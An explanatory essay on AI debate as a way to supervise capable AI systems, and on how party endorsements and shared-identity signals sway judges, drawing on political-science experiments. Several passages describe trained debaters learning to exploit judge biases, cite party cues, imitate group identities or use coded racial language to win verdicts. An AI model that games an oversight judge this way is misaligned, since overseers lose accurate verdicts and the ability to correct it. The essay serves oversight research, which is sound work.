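# Party Cues and Shared-Identity Signals in AI Debate

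## AI debate and the political shortcuts available to its judges

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people checking their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

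Researchers have mostly tested AI debate on questions with known answers, such as what happens in a short story or whether a mathematical solution is correct. Few political questions have known answers. A judge deciding whether a government should license large AI models may weigh the arguments, but may also notice which party supports licensing or which debater sounds like a member of the judge's own social group. How much to trust the verdict depends on how strongly these shortcuts influence judges and on whether training would teach debaters to use them.

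### How the debate game works

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner based on a simple instruction, such as to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

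The verdict matters because it serves as the training reward, and reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version from Google DeepMind. A model writes a solution to a problem, the same model in a second role criticises it, and a weaker judge model votes eight times on whether the solution should win. Each side's reward is its share of the votes, so if six of the eight go to the solution, its side receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Apart from penalties for length and formatting, the votes determine the whole reward, so a debater earns no separate credit for being right.

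Debate could produce honesty because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob leads at first. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge knew about neither the problem nor its remedy, but learned of both from the debaters. A complete case for Bali would contain every consideration and every possible reply, a tree of arguments too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single branch of that tree. If both debaters are strong and choose their best available moves, the way that branch ends is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better.

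The idea also has a mathematical form. Replace the judge with a fast procedure *H* that reads a question *q* and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she can find a statement *x* that *H* still accepts after every reply *y* open to Bob. Each further round adds another quantifier. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks the answer of one system, with no opponent to challenge it, reaches only the class NP, which most computer scientists believe to be much smaller.

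This result assumes that *H* has limited computing power but makes no errors, an idealisation that matters a good deal in politics. A debater playing optimally will find whatever *H* accepts. If *H* leans towards statements that mention the party *H* favours, that debater will mention it.

Whether debate works with human judges depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard this as an empirical question that has to be tested in each setting.

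### Questions without an answer key

On a reading-comprehension question, an experimenter can look up whether the judge chose correctly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, built their scoring on this. They let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, and scored the judge by

log₂ p* − 0.05t,

where *p\** is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. Each debater scored log₂ *p*, with *p* the probability that the judge gave to that debater's own answer. Now move the same apparatus to the licensing of AI models. Nobody can fill in *p\**, so nobody can compute the judge's score. The debaters' scores come out exactly as before. Training could continue without a hitch, and no number would show it going wrong.

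Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that developers want debate for problems with no other source of truth, since they would train on such a source if they had one. But without one, "there is no way to measure whether debate produced the correct answer". They propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and working up to harder ones. Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments among the tasks that lack ground-truth labels, and ran their own tests on mathematics, which has them.

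It isn't obvious what a correct answer to a question of value would be. Irving and Askell suggest it is the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and an awareness of their own biases, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Even then, they expect some disagreements between people and between cultures to persist. Two careful judges might still disagree about how much innovation a country should give up for safety, and their disagreement wouldn't show that either was wrong. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions, where they note that neither the debaters nor the judge has access to the truth. They think the setting deserves study anyway, because poor training signals on subjective questions could amplify bias or sycophancy, which is telling people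 what they want to hear.

Questions of strategy, about which course of action would best serve an agreed goal, do have answers. Licensing either would or would not delay the release of a dangerous model. But the outcome may not be known until years after the verdict, and nobody can observe the same country without licensing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses a related class of "fuzzy" tasks in safety research, and warns that optimisation concentrates a system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The post version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that debate may fail on such tasks because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. For example, if ten senators from one party back a bill, their endorsements may reflect one party decision rather than ten separate assessments.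 A judge who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence would then overestimate the support for the bill, even though every endorsement is real.

The judge's own convictions can also affect the verdict. Irving and colleagues ask what happens if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob's rebuttal may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. Psychologists call the tendency to rate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic belief bias, and Irving and colleagues expect the best debaters to try to influence it. That would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt if it is harder. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge as having neutral priors and not knowing which side the untrusted model favours, but few voters approach a partisan question that way.

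Errors that judges share are more worrying than random ones, which tend to cancel out over many verdicts. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explores a protocol for the case where people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. But trained debaters influence which questions reach the human, so the questions that come up in debate may be concentrated in that fraction even if people are right about nearly everything they normally encounter. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε experimentally when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply offered two partial remedies. One is to spend more time and expertise on some of the questions to get better answers. The other, which the reply conceded "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly.

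### The request for biased judges

These doubts go back to the original proposal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, then concede that a reader could believe debate works in this game but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong at the start. For future work, they propose human experiments on value judgments to test whether debate works "even in situations involving moral questions where the judge is biased". They thought researchers could run these experiments without waiting for better language models, because people could play the debaters.

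The following year, Irving and Askell argued that the field needed social scientists because most AI safety researchers come from machine learning, which is not enough background for designing rigorous experiments on human judgment. In a notice on OpenAI's website, they added that the company was starting the research and hiring social scientists full time.

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. If a judge has a bias but drops it once a debater points it out, the resulting debates could be unbiased. A judge who readily accepts statements that reinforce the bias would get debates more biased than the judge was at first. Irving and Askell guess that a threshold of judging ability separates the two outcomes, though they call this only an intuition and say the threshold could vary widely from question to question. Their examples of human bias include in-group bias, or favouring one's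 own group. They also imagine an AI system that learns to put policy arguments into coded racial language because the arguments then sound more convincing.

Irving and Askell suggest testing for bias by adding a few steps of debate to a hiring decision that Bertrand and Mullainathan had studied. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers around 5,000 résumés, randomly varying whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American, to see whether the name alone changed the response. No one knows which applicant deserves a call, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it, so researchers can look for bias without knowing the right decision. A researcher could test a political debate the same way by swapping the party names, keeping every argument, and checking whether the verdict changes. I think any such test is an imperfect parallel, because a party's backing may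 hold some information about a bill, while a name holds none about an applicant's ability.

Two later papers report experiments with judges who held strong prior beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about unfamiliar technologies. In both, however, the claims were factual and had known answers.

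### Policy content, party cues and identity signals

In a hypothetical debate on whether the United States should require a licence for large AI models, one debater argues for the licence, the other argues against it, and the judge is a voter with an ordinary attachment to one political party.

The debate game is meant to produce exchanges about policy content, meaning what a proposal would do and the arguments and evidence about its effects. The debater in favour can argue, for example, that a licence would let inspectors test a model for dangerous abilities before release, while the developer can still fix it. The opponent can reply that inspectors have no reliable tests or that small firms could not afford the wait.

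The debater can also offer a party cue, which is information about which party, or which party's leaders, support or oppose a position. For example, a debater might say, "Senate Democrats support the licensing bill, and Senate Republicans oppose it." This statement doesn't describe the effects of a licence, so its influence depends on the judge's view of the two parties, and it may well push a Democrat and a Republican in opposite directions. The question can also contain a cue. If it mentions "the Democrats' licensing bill", the judge has the cue before the argument starts.

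An identity signal is anything in a message that states or implies that the speaker belongs to a political or social group. An example is "Those of us who grew up in farm country know better than to let a distant company write its own rules." This sentence is about the speaker and mentions no party or leader, whereas a party cue is about who backs a policy. If an AI system said it, it would also be false, since the system didn't grow up anywhere. But an AI debater could drop the opening words, keep the phrases that people in farm country use, and perhaps send the same signal without saying anything false.

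Real sentences mix shared-identity signals, party cues and arguments. "As a Republican, I support our senators' licence because it would catch dangerous models early" contains all three. To find out which one moved the judge, an experimenter has to vary each separately.

The claim that lies are harder to defend than to expose does not apply when a debater accurately reports a party's position, because the opponent has no lie to expose. The opponent can still argue that the endorsement deserves little weight, or cite a rival endorsement. The judge is not necessarily wrong to give the endorsement weight, since a person short of time may have good reason to rely on a party that shares their goals.

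### Consultancy and percentage points

Researchers measure what the opposing debater contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. In the version Michael and colleagues used, the consultant has a 50% chance of arguing for the correct answer, and the judge asks questions and decides when to stop. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, which keeps the amount of argument per round equal. They meant this setup as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training models on people's ratings. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this practice trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

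A consultant's even chance of being correct has no meaning on a political question. Carro and colleagues kept consultancy for their subjective questions and had the consultant choose a side. Comparing consultancy with debate is still useful for such questions, because a debater who cites a party's support or poses as a neighbour faces an opponent with a reason to object, and a consultant does not.

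Researchers can't measure accuracy here, but they can measure how far opinion moves. They randomly divide people into two groups, show one group a message, and compare the share of each group that supports the policy. If 44% support licensing without the message and 50% with it, the effect is 6 percentage points. The relative increase is nearly 14%, so it matters which unit is reported. When people answer on a scale from 0 to 100, the effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, in scale points. That average can rise without anyone moving from opposition to support.

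An average over a whole sample can hide the effect of a party cue. Suppose a cue raises support by 10 points among co-partisans (members of the party it names) and lowers it by 10 points among out-partisans (members of the opposing party). In a sample split evenly between the two groups, the average effect is zero, even though the cue moved both. Studies of party cues therefore need to report results by party. Even then, the results measure how much support changed, not whether the people who moved ended up with better-founded opinions.

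A cue's effect on verdicts can also be measured in percentage points, which convert directly into reward under the scheme that Kenton and colleagues used. A cue that raised a debater's share of the judge's votes by 6 percentage points would add 0.06 to that debater's expected reward and subtract 0.06 from its opponent's.

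## How much a party endorsement moves policy opinions

A party's endorsement can outweigh the content of a policy, even among people with strong views on the subject. Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) showed this in four experiments on welfare with American undergraduates. Later studies of broader samples suggest the effect is usually smaller, depends on the issue and partly fades within days.

### Cohen's welfare policies

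For his first experiment, Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who had said earlier in the term that they felt strongly about welfare. He told them he was studying memory for current events and gave each an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal.

The proposal had two versions. The generous one paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and provided full medical insurance, food stamps, help with housing and day care, job training and two years of college tuition. It limited benefits to eight years but guaranteed a job afterwards. The strict one paid $250 a month, covered only part of the family's medical insurance, ended for good after 18 months and offered none of the other services. The first was at least as generous as any American programme of the time, and the second was at least as strict.

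The report also gave the parties' positions. Some students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy, and for the others Cohen reversed the percentages. He added a short quotation from a politician on each side. The students then rated their support from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Cohen dropped seven students who had badly misremembered the report or guessed its purpose. The remaining 72 gave these average ratings:

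| Policy and its backers | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Strict, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Strict, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh policy from Democrats to a lavish one from Republicans, while conservatives preferred the lavish Republican policy to the harsh Democratic one. Averaged over the two policies, liberals rated a policy 2.3 points higher when their own party supported it than when their party opposed it, and conservatives rated it 2.8 points higher.

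Cohen concludes that once students knew where the parties stood, the policy's objective content had no persuasive effect. I'd put it less strongly. Party endorsements did remove the split in which conservatives favoured the strict version and liberals the generous one, but the table shows that when Republicans backed the proposal, both groups rated the generous version more than a point above the strict one. Cohen had not predicted this preference, and suggests among other explanations that people trust a party more when it argues against its expected position.

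The second experiment, with 54 liberal students, measured their opinions of the policies without a party cue. The generous policy scored 4.75 and the strict one 3.31. The order reversed among students who saw party positions. They gave the strict policy 5.00 when it came from Democrats and the generous policy 3.20 when it came from Republicans. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as readily as the others did.

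These reports still contained the politicians' quotations, so students might have been responding to the arguments rather than the party. Cohen therefore ran a smaller study in which 29 liberals read about the generous policy and some also learned, from percentages alone, that Democrats opposed it. Support on the seven-point scale averaged 4.07 with this information and 5.20 without it, so the party cue alone lowered support by about 1.1 points.

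Another possibility was that students judged each policy against an imagined alternative. A liberal who reads that Democrats want to pay $250 a month might assume that Republicans want to pay even less. In the third experiment, Cohen showed 31 conservatives a generous and a strict policy side by side, so they didn't have to imagine the alternative. Without party labels, they preferred the strict policy, by 4.71 to 3.00. When the report attributed the generous policy to Republicans and the strict one to Democrats, they preferred the generous policy, by 5.00 to 3.57. Both groups recalled about ten details of the proposals, so the cue had not simply stopped people from reading.

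### How the cue changed the policy people had in mind

In Cohen's fourth experiment, 49 liberal students received a report on a government programme that offered job training and work to poor people. Some also learned that Democrats opposed the programme and Republicans supported it. Average support was 4.97 without the party cue and 3.67 with it.

Cohen then asked the students to write an editorial for or against the programme. He told them a campus institute would use the editorials to inform public policy. The share who wrote in favour fell by 47 percentage points, from 76% without the cue to 29% with it.

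The students had all read about the same programme, but their editorials described it differently. The report promised "gainful employment" but did not specify what kind of jobs people would get. Among students who knew that Democrats opposed the programme, 54% described it as harsh on balance, for example as a way of dumping poor people into menial labour, compared with 16% of the others. Students who had not seen the cue gave roughly equal weight to personal responsibility and to helping people in need, while those who had seen it put much more weight on direct help, which made a programme built around work look like the wrong answer.

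Cohen argues that people use a party's position to infer what a policy means, and then assume facts and a moral purpose that fit. In support, he reports that the party cue's effect on students' attitudes disappeared once he statistically controlled for how conservative the programme seemed to them, how favourable their thoughts about it were, and which values their editorials stressed.

However, this test can't establish the order of events, because a student might turn against the programme first and look for reasons afterwards. The editorials are especially open to this reading, because students chose a form for supporters or opponents and then had to defend that choice. Random assignment shows that the cue changed both the students' support and their descriptions of the programme, but not that one change caused the other. If Cohen is right about the order, a debater who names a party early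 could change how the judge interprets later arguments.

### Denying the influence

Students in all four experiments said their party had influenced them little. In the first, they rated the contribution of the policy's details at 5.71 out of 7 and their own philosophy of government at 5.88, but the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at only 3.25. Students in the fourth experiment thought party lawmakers influenced other people more than themselves, rating that influence at 3.43 for themselves, 5.24 for the average Democrat at their school and 5.61 for the average Republican.

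Embarrassment probably doesn't explain the denial, because the pattern was the same in the 29-person study, where students sealed anonymous questionnaires in envelopes and dropped them into a box.

Cohen also compared students who had seen a party cue with students who hadn't. If people noticed the cue's influence, those who had seen it should report more influence from their party. The difference was not statistically significant in any of four comparisons, and Cohen concludes that people are blind to the effect. But the groups were small, and all four differences were about half a point in the expected direction. Students may have been partly aware of the influence but still underrated it.

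Asking a debate's judges whether a party cue affected them is therefore no substitute for swapping the party names and comparing the verdicts.

Cohen acknowledged several limits to his experiments. The participants were students he had selected for their strong political views. The reports gave both parties' positions, so it's unclear whether participants were following their own party or reacting against the other. He also accepted that a more extreme policy might have produced different results. For example, liberals might well resist a Democratic proposal to end all state and federal assistance.

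### Trump's conflicting positions

Outside an experiment, party and ideology usually align, so when a Republican adopts a conservative position that Republican leaders also hold, an observer can't tell whether loyalty or principle produced the agreement. Cohen separated the two by inventing party positions. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could use real statements because Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative ones on the same issues.

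Researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Americans on subjects that included abortion, immigration, guns, health care and climate change. They randomly assigned people to see no mention of Trump, his liberal statements or his conservative ones. According to *Does political party trump ideology?* from BYU News, some people in the group shown liberal statements read that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour, then answered whether they supported it too.

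Many people moved towards whichever position the survey attributed to Trump. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him, whether the position was liberal or conservative. The result for self-described conservatives is the most revealing, because a commitment to conservative principles should have made them resist a liberal cue. Barber and Pope infer that group loyalty motivates opinion more strongly than ideological principle does. They also found weaker evidence that Barack Obama's positions influenced Democrats.

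Political knowledge made no difference in Cohen's experiments. He suggests that his students all read carefully, whatever they knew, because most expected a memory test. People answering an ordinary survey have less reason to read carefully.

Barber and Pope repeated the design around the 2018 congressional elections with 978 people and 20 issues, and the main results held. They scored each answer as 1 for supporting the liberal position, 0 for "don't know" and −1 for opposing it. Among Republicans who cared most about an issue, a liberal statement from Trump raised the average score by 0.22, equivalent to 11 in every 100 people switching from opposition to support.

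Trump was an unusual party leader, and Barber and Pope concede they can't tell how much of the effect came from him and how much from his party. No Democratic leader had taken both sides of so many issues, so they had no equivalent test for Democrats.

### Differences between issues

An experiment on welfare can precisely estimate how much a party endorsement moves opinions on welfare but leave its effect on opinions about trade or gun control unknown. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, notes that effect sizes differ substantially from study to study, which makes it hard to generalise from any one of them. When two studies disagree, the cause may be the issues they asked about as much as the participants or the cues.

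The effect of a party endorsement may vary with how much people care about the issue. Barber and Pope tested this with their 20 issues in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (2023). They asked each person to rate the importance of every issue several weeks before showing anyone a cue, which made the rating less likely to influence later answers.

Republicans who cared more about an issue responded less to a liberal cue from Trump and more to a conservative cue. The liberal cue moved people who didn't care at all by 0.32 and people who cared very much by 0.22, a reduction of about 30%. The conservative cue moved people who didn't care by 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero, and people who cared very much by 0.18.

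The estimates for people who don't care about an issue are shaky, because participants called most issues important and chose "not at all important" only 3% of the time. Even on the issues they cared about most, Republicans moved noticeably in a liberal direction when they heard that Trump had.

Barber and Pope found that the strength of the cue was related to how important the issue was to each person, but they found no relationship with its importance to the public as a whole. To predict how a cue would affect a debate's judge, a researcher would therefore have to ask how important the issue is to that judge, rather than rely on national polls.

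### Three days later

A party cue's effect would matter little for public opinion if it disappeared when the survey ended. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* (2021), Tappin and Hewitt asked Americans about five policies, including a single-payer healthcare system and foreign aid. For each policy, they randomly chose whether to show each person the opposing positions of Trump and Obama. Three days later they asked for opinions again without the cues, and 773 people completed both surveys.

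In the first survey, the cue moved people about half a point towards their own party's position on a seven-point scale. That is less than half the effect of Cohen's bare cue on his committed students. It may be larger than the effect on a typical issue, because Tappin and Hewitt chose issues on which Tappin's earlier research had found at least moderate effects. A larger initial effect made it easier to detect any effect that remained.

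About 48% of the effect remained after three days, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 10% to 84%. The pattern looked similar on all five issues, although the statistical model pulled the five estimates somewhat closer together.

To check whether people were only repeating answers they remembered, Tappin and Hewitt showed a random part of the sample the cues in the first survey without asking for their opinions. Three days later, the effect on this group was at least as large as on the rest of the sample, so these people had apparently retained something from the cue itself.

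How long the effect lasts beyond that is unclear. In the only earlier experiment Tappin and Hewitt knew of, by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, a much smaller initial effect had vanished after ten days. The effects of substantive information seem to last longer. In another experiment they cite, newspaper opinion pieces kept about half of their initial effect for up to a month. But these results come from different studies on different issues, so the comparison is only suggestive.

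How long a cue's effect lasts matters less in a single debate, because the judge gives a verdict soon after reading the cue, so even an effect that fades in a week can decide who wins.

Voters also hear about real policies over months, from many sources. *Do voters follow?* surveyed Norwegian voters four times before, during and after the government's 2014 proposal to ban street begging. Party cues had only modest effects as the proposal gained attention. When one party changed its position, its voters didn't automatically follow.

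### Cues without an argument to compete with

Most of these experiments gave participants very little information besides the party cue. Barber and Pope's participants typically saw a one-sentence policy, and Tappin and Hewitt's saw a single question, such as whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve. Someone who has never thought about that question has almost nothing to base an answer on except the names of the people for and against it. The political scientist John Bullock made the lack of policy detail a central criticism of party-cue research in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011).

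Cohen's reports contained much more policy content, and in his fourth experiment he also varied the quality of the argument. Some students read general appeals to economic and ethical principles, while others read scientific evidence that the job programme worked. Students who knew that Democrats opposed the programme still recognised the scientific evidence as strong, but it had no measurable effect on their support. This would be a serious warning for debate if it held up in a larger study, but the experiment had only 49 students across four conditions, or about 12 in each, so it could easily have missed a real benefit from the better argument.

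No one in these experiments answered the cue, either. In a debate on licensing AI models, an opponent could point out that several senators had broken with their party. Such a reply might help, since Barber and Pope cite work by Alexander Agadjanian in which conflicting information from within a party weakened the cue. Tappin and Hewitt measured their half-point effect in people who had read no arguments for either side, so it can't be applied to a judge who has just read several rounds of argument from both. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, Tappin and McKay (2026) describe earlier tests of whether policy information or careful thinking changes a cue's influence as "a string of mixed results".

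## Whether detailed argument displaces the endorsement

A Republican judge who knows that Republican senators oppose a licensing bill may read a strong case for it. The judge might dismiss the case because the party has taken a side, or might find it persuasive but give the senators' opposition as much weight as before. Dismissal would be the more serious failure, since good arguments would have no effect whenever a debater mentioned a party. But a judge who considers the arguments carefully and still gives the party full weight can also reach a verdict that the arguments alone wouldn't support.

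Researchers therefore need to know both whether arguments persuade people whose party disagrees and whether knowing more about a policy makes the party's position matter less. The two questions are easy to confuse. Recent large experiments suggest that arguments keep their persuasive force when a party cue points the other way, and that the cue has somewhat less influence when people learn what the policy would do.

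### Arguments against a leader's position

In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand looked for signs of dismissal. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans, all Republicans who had voted for Trump in 2020 or Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. Each person gave opinions on five of 24 issues, which included the death penalty, foreign aid and tariffs on Chinese imports.

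Before people answered, the researchers showed them their party leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. The researchers used 48 messages, an average of two per issue. The one that Trump voters saw on waterboarding, an interrogation technique that simulates drowning, cited a 2014 Senate report that found such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence, and argued that useless information could not justify torture. This directly contradicted Trump, who had said in 2017 that waterboarding worked.

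If party loyalty makes people discount opposing arguments, a message should move opinion less among people who have just read where their leader stands. The design allows a simple check, which compares

(both − cue only) with (message only − neither),

where each term is a group's average answer on a seven-point scale. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that the message moved people by a similar amount in either case. The pattern held across issues, demographic groups and different kinds of leader cue. They conclude that people treated the cue and the message as independent pieces of information and combined them.

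The leader's position often moved people more than the message did, so someone who read both could end up closer to the leader than someone who read neither. In an account for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Rand and Tappin write that arguments and evidence can change minds "even if only a little bit at a time".

The statistical work appears sound. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, blindly reproduced the main results and ran several further checks, and the findings held. Because they reanalysed data from the original experiment, their work can rule out many errors of analysis but can't show whether the result would hold for other people or other messages.

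The experiment doesn't establish why the leader's position affected people's support. *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), a press release from MIT's business school, attributes the influence of party cues to the useful information they contain rather than to blind loyalty. But a loyal Republican could weigh the argument about waterboarding fairly and then add a fixed amount of support because Trump was in favour. Their answers would show the same pattern as those of someone who considered Trump well informed about interrogation. The result counts against the idea that loyalty distorts how people read arguments, but loyalty may still affect how much they support a policy.

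According to the press release, different messages might also have given different results, and the leaders' positions came without the justifications and talking points that partisan media usually supply. A debater who cites a party would supply them. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand suspect that their messages worked partly by appealing to values and identities other than party. The waterboarding message, for example, ends with "America is better than that", an appeal to national identity. The experiment therefore shows that a leader's position doesn't cancel a persuasive message, but some of what persuaded people may not have been policy content.

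Some earlier research found that people dismissed arguments much more. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) argued that conflict between the parties changes how citizens form opinions. In a passage quoted by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, they say that partisans in a polarised environment follow their party however weak or strong its argument, and ignore opposing arguments they would otherwise consider strong. They also say that people who reason this way become more confident in their opinions.

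This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 survey, since American parties were hardly less polarised by then. The newer experiment covered a range of issues and messages, so an unusual topic is less likely to have produced the result. But it is too early to rule out that a vivid enough party cue could make a judge ignore the arguments.

Citizens deciding on real ballot measures also responded to information that contradicted their party. Boudreau and MacKenzie (2014), in *Informing the Electorate*, asked people about initiatives, which are proposed laws that voters approve or reject directly, and gave them the parties' positions, policy information, both, or neither. People who received both moved away from their party's position when the policy information gave them a compelling reason to do so. That condition is important for debate because an opponent tries to make each reason look less compelling.

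### Sixteen paragraphs about Medicaid

In his own experiments, Bullock gave people much more policy detail than earlier researchers usually had, using a long newspaper article about a Wisconsin bill to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. His *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011) reproduces the article, which he modelled on a real Associated Press report about cuts in Missouri.

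One version of the bill expanded Medicaid. It increased coverage for nearly 100,000 recipients, abolished their small charges for doctor visits, and raised the monthly income limit for a single parent of two from $1,334 to $2,184. The other version cut coverage for about the same number of people, raised charges, and ended some services, such as dental care.

Bullock also varied what people read about the parties' positions. Some read nothing about them. Others read that 80 of 89 House Democrats had voted for the bill and 62 of 69 House Republicans against it, or the same figures with the parties reversed. Everyone read arguments on both sides. In the version that expanded Medicaid, supporters said the bill would protect disabled and elderly people and parents without coverage, while opponents warned of a budget deficit, higher taxes and less money for schools.

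These arguments stayed the same when the parties swapped positions. For example, an opponent named David Toolan gave the same speech about protecting the state's children and finances whether he was described as a Republican legislator, a Democratic legislator or the chair of a non-profit group.

Bullock expressed his results as percentages of the answer scale's full length. Across two experiments, with 2,473 and 3,713 American adults, switching the policy from an expansion to a cut moved attitudes by 21% to 28%, while reversing the parties' positions moved them by 9% to 11%. By the same calculation, changing the policy moved the attitudes of Cohen's students by 15% to 21%, and changing the parties' positions moved them by 25% to 43%.

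The party cues didn't stop Bullock's participants from thinking about the policy either. Bullock thinks people rarely have even modest information about policies, but when they do, it seems to affect their attitudes at least as much as cues from party leaders.

The long article may explain the difference from Cohen's results, and an earlier experiment by Berinsky fits this explanation. He gave 4,019 adults only one to three sentences about the reasons for a military intervention in South Korea and the likely casualties. As Bullock summarises the results, changing these details moved support by 5% to 12%, while changing both parties from opposition to support moved it by 12% to 22%. These studies differ in their participants, subjects and years as well as in how much people read, so comparing them can't show that extra detail weakened the cue.

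Comparing the size of a policy effect with that of a party effect is also problematic. Bullock's policy effect of 21% to 28% comes from comparing the expansion of a health programme with a cut to it, which is a very large contrast. More similar bills would presumably have produced a smaller policy effect, making the party cue look more powerful by comparison.

In a debate about one licensing bill, the bill stays the same and the debaters argue about its consequences, so Bullock's policy effect is weak evidence of how far a better argument would move the judge. His party effect is more useful. Among people who had read ten paragraphs of policy detail and heard from both sides, reversing which party supported the policy still made a difference of about a tenth of the scale. Mentioning a party's support to a judge who would otherwise have heard nothing about it would probably have a smaller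 effect.

### Information and effort

To test whether policy information weakens a cue, an experimenter has to give the information to only some people and see whether the cue moves them less than the others. Tappin and McKay did this in two large experiments with American adults.

The study tested a long-standing theory that party cues are heuristics, or rules of thumb, which people rely on when they lack information about a policy, don't want to think hard about it, or both. If the theory is right, giving people information or making them think harder should weaken the cue's influence.

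Tappin and McKay tested separately whether policy information and mental effort weaken the influence of party cues. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, some people received factual details about the policies, while others faced conditions that demanded more mental effort. The policy details weakened the party cue's influence, but the extra effort had no measurable effect on it.

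Someone who knows nothing about a policy doesn't learn its effects by thinking harder. If the same holds for judges, telling a judge to think carefully would reduce a party cue's influence less than explaining what the licensing bill requires, whom it covers and what happens to a developer who ignores it.

Information had a similar effect on how people assigned blame after Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* describes an experiment by Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo in which people tended to blame officials of the opposing party. Their judgments became less partisan when they learned each official's job. This gave them a better reason than party to hold a particular official responsible, even though the information included no argument in anyone's favour.

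However, a judgment can be just as partisan when the party cue is weaker. The NOMIS Foundation, which supports McKay's research, points out that some people may use policy details to make an informed choice, while others may search them for new signs of which position suits their social group. A reader who learns that a licensing bill would create a federal inspectorate might guess which party supports it and answer accordingly. Telling that reader the party's position would then add little, so an experimenter would record a weaker party cue even though party had influenced the answer.

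The effect's strength also varied by issue, so the average across policies is a poor guide to what would happen in a debate about licensing AI models.

### How both findings can hold

These results appear to conflict. Tappin and McKay found that information weakened the cue's influence, while Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found no meaningful difference in the text's effect between people who saw the cue and people who didn't. In an experiment with a cue and a text, if reading the text makes the cue less influential, the text's effect must differ between those two groups.

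A likely explanation is that the studies used different kinds of text. A message against waterboarding pushes every reader in the same direction. A factual description of a policy may push readers in different directions, depending on what they had assumed about the policy. The invented figures below show how each kind of text might affect average support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What people read about the policy | Told that their party opposes it | Told that their party supports it | Difference made by the party |
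|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| One sentence and an argument against it | 34 | 54 | 20 |
| One sentence and a factual description | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| The description and equally strong arguments on both sides | 45 | 55 | 10 |

The argument against the policy lowers people's support by 6 points whichever position their party takes. The party's position still changes support by 20 points.

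The factual description leaves average support at 50 but halves the effect of the party's position. Without the description, people had to guess what the policy involved, and they imagined something they would like if their party supported it and something worse if their party opposed it. The description corrects these guesses, lowering support by 5 points among people whose party supported the policy and raising it by 5 among those whose party opposed it.

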